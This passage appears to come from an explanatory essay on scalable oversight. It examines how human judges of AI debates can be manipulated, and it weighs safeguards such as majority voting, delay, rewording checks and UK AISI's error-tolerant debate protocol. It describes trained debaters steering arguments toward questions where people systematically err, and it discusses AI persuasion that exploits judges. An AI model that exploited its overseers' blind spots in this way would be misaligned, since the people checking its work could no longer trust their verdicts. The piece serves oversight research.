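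An opponent can help only if it notices the trick and explains it in a way that undoes the effect. People can know about framing and still respond to it, as many philosophers did. The opponent may also be outmatched. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues that compared four kinds of oversight game. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success declined in all four as the supervised system grew stronger.

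Giving the judge more time is a simpler safeguard, but it helped only with photographs shown briefly, not with the trolley cases. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that people can give poor feedback on difficult examples even with perfect information and extra time.

A long delay does weaken persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Waiting before deciding might remove much of a manipulative argument's influence. But the human persuaders' effect had also faded, from 7.3 points to too small to detect, so a delay may weaken good arguments as much as bad ones.

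Several judges can be more accurate than one if their errors are independent. If three judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time. But if a trick reduces each judge's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Voting averages out individual mistakes, but an exploitable direction that works on most people would cause shared mistakes, which voting amplifies.

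Carro and colleagues found that the majority vote of small groups rose from 43% correct before a debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65%. Discussion among the judges didn't improve accuracy, which was 63% before it and 62% after. These debaters weren't trained against human judges, so the experiment doesn't show how well voting would resist arguments optimized for their effect on people.

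When judges' errors are correlated, a large panel can be little better than a single judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors of judges that were copies of one AI model. At a correlation of 0.7, seven judges provide about as much information as 1.35 independent ones. Mixing models from different developers did not make the errors independent. People presumably differ from one another more than copies of a model do, but the study did not test people.

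Rewording checks test directly for an irrelevant influence by changing the presentation to see whether the verdict changes. The simplest version swaps the order of the two sides, as Carro and colleagues did to balance out any advantage of position. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, a description of a research project, proposes a broader test that would move the same advantage from one side of a debate to the other to see whether the winner changes. It reports no results.

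Such a check resembles the flipped perturbations in the image experiments. Its weakness is that someone must identify the advantage before they can move it. A neutral restatement of both cases would not require that, but it might leave out something relevant or keep the feature that influences people.

UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a different safeguard, which tolerates errors without locating them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, assumes that a human judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions. One debater, Alice, defends a statement, and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may overwrite the judge's answers to any set of questions that he chooses, provided the set is small enough:

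Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from a distribution μ

Here R(x) is 1 if Bob rejects the human answer to question x, and μ describes how often each question comes up. When both have unlimited reasoning ability, Alice can win only if her argument still holds after losing any set of human answers that Bob is allowed to reject. An argument that depends on a single human judgment would fail, but one with many separate supports could succeed.

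The argument depends heavily on which questions μ covers. Suppose people would be wrong about 10,000 of a million ordinary questions, or 1%. Trained debaters might steer every debate toward unusual questions among those 10,000. The judge would then be wrong every time, even though the error rate on ordinary questions was still 1%. UK AISI acknowledges this problem and has no complete solution.

A reader also asked how an experiment could measure ε when many questions have no known right answer. One suggestion was to compare people's answers with those of larger, more expert teams with more time. For moral questions, this would in effect make reflective endorsement the standard, and it would miss any error the experts share. The other suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. This would base the allowance for human error on what is practical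 instead of on how often people are wrong.
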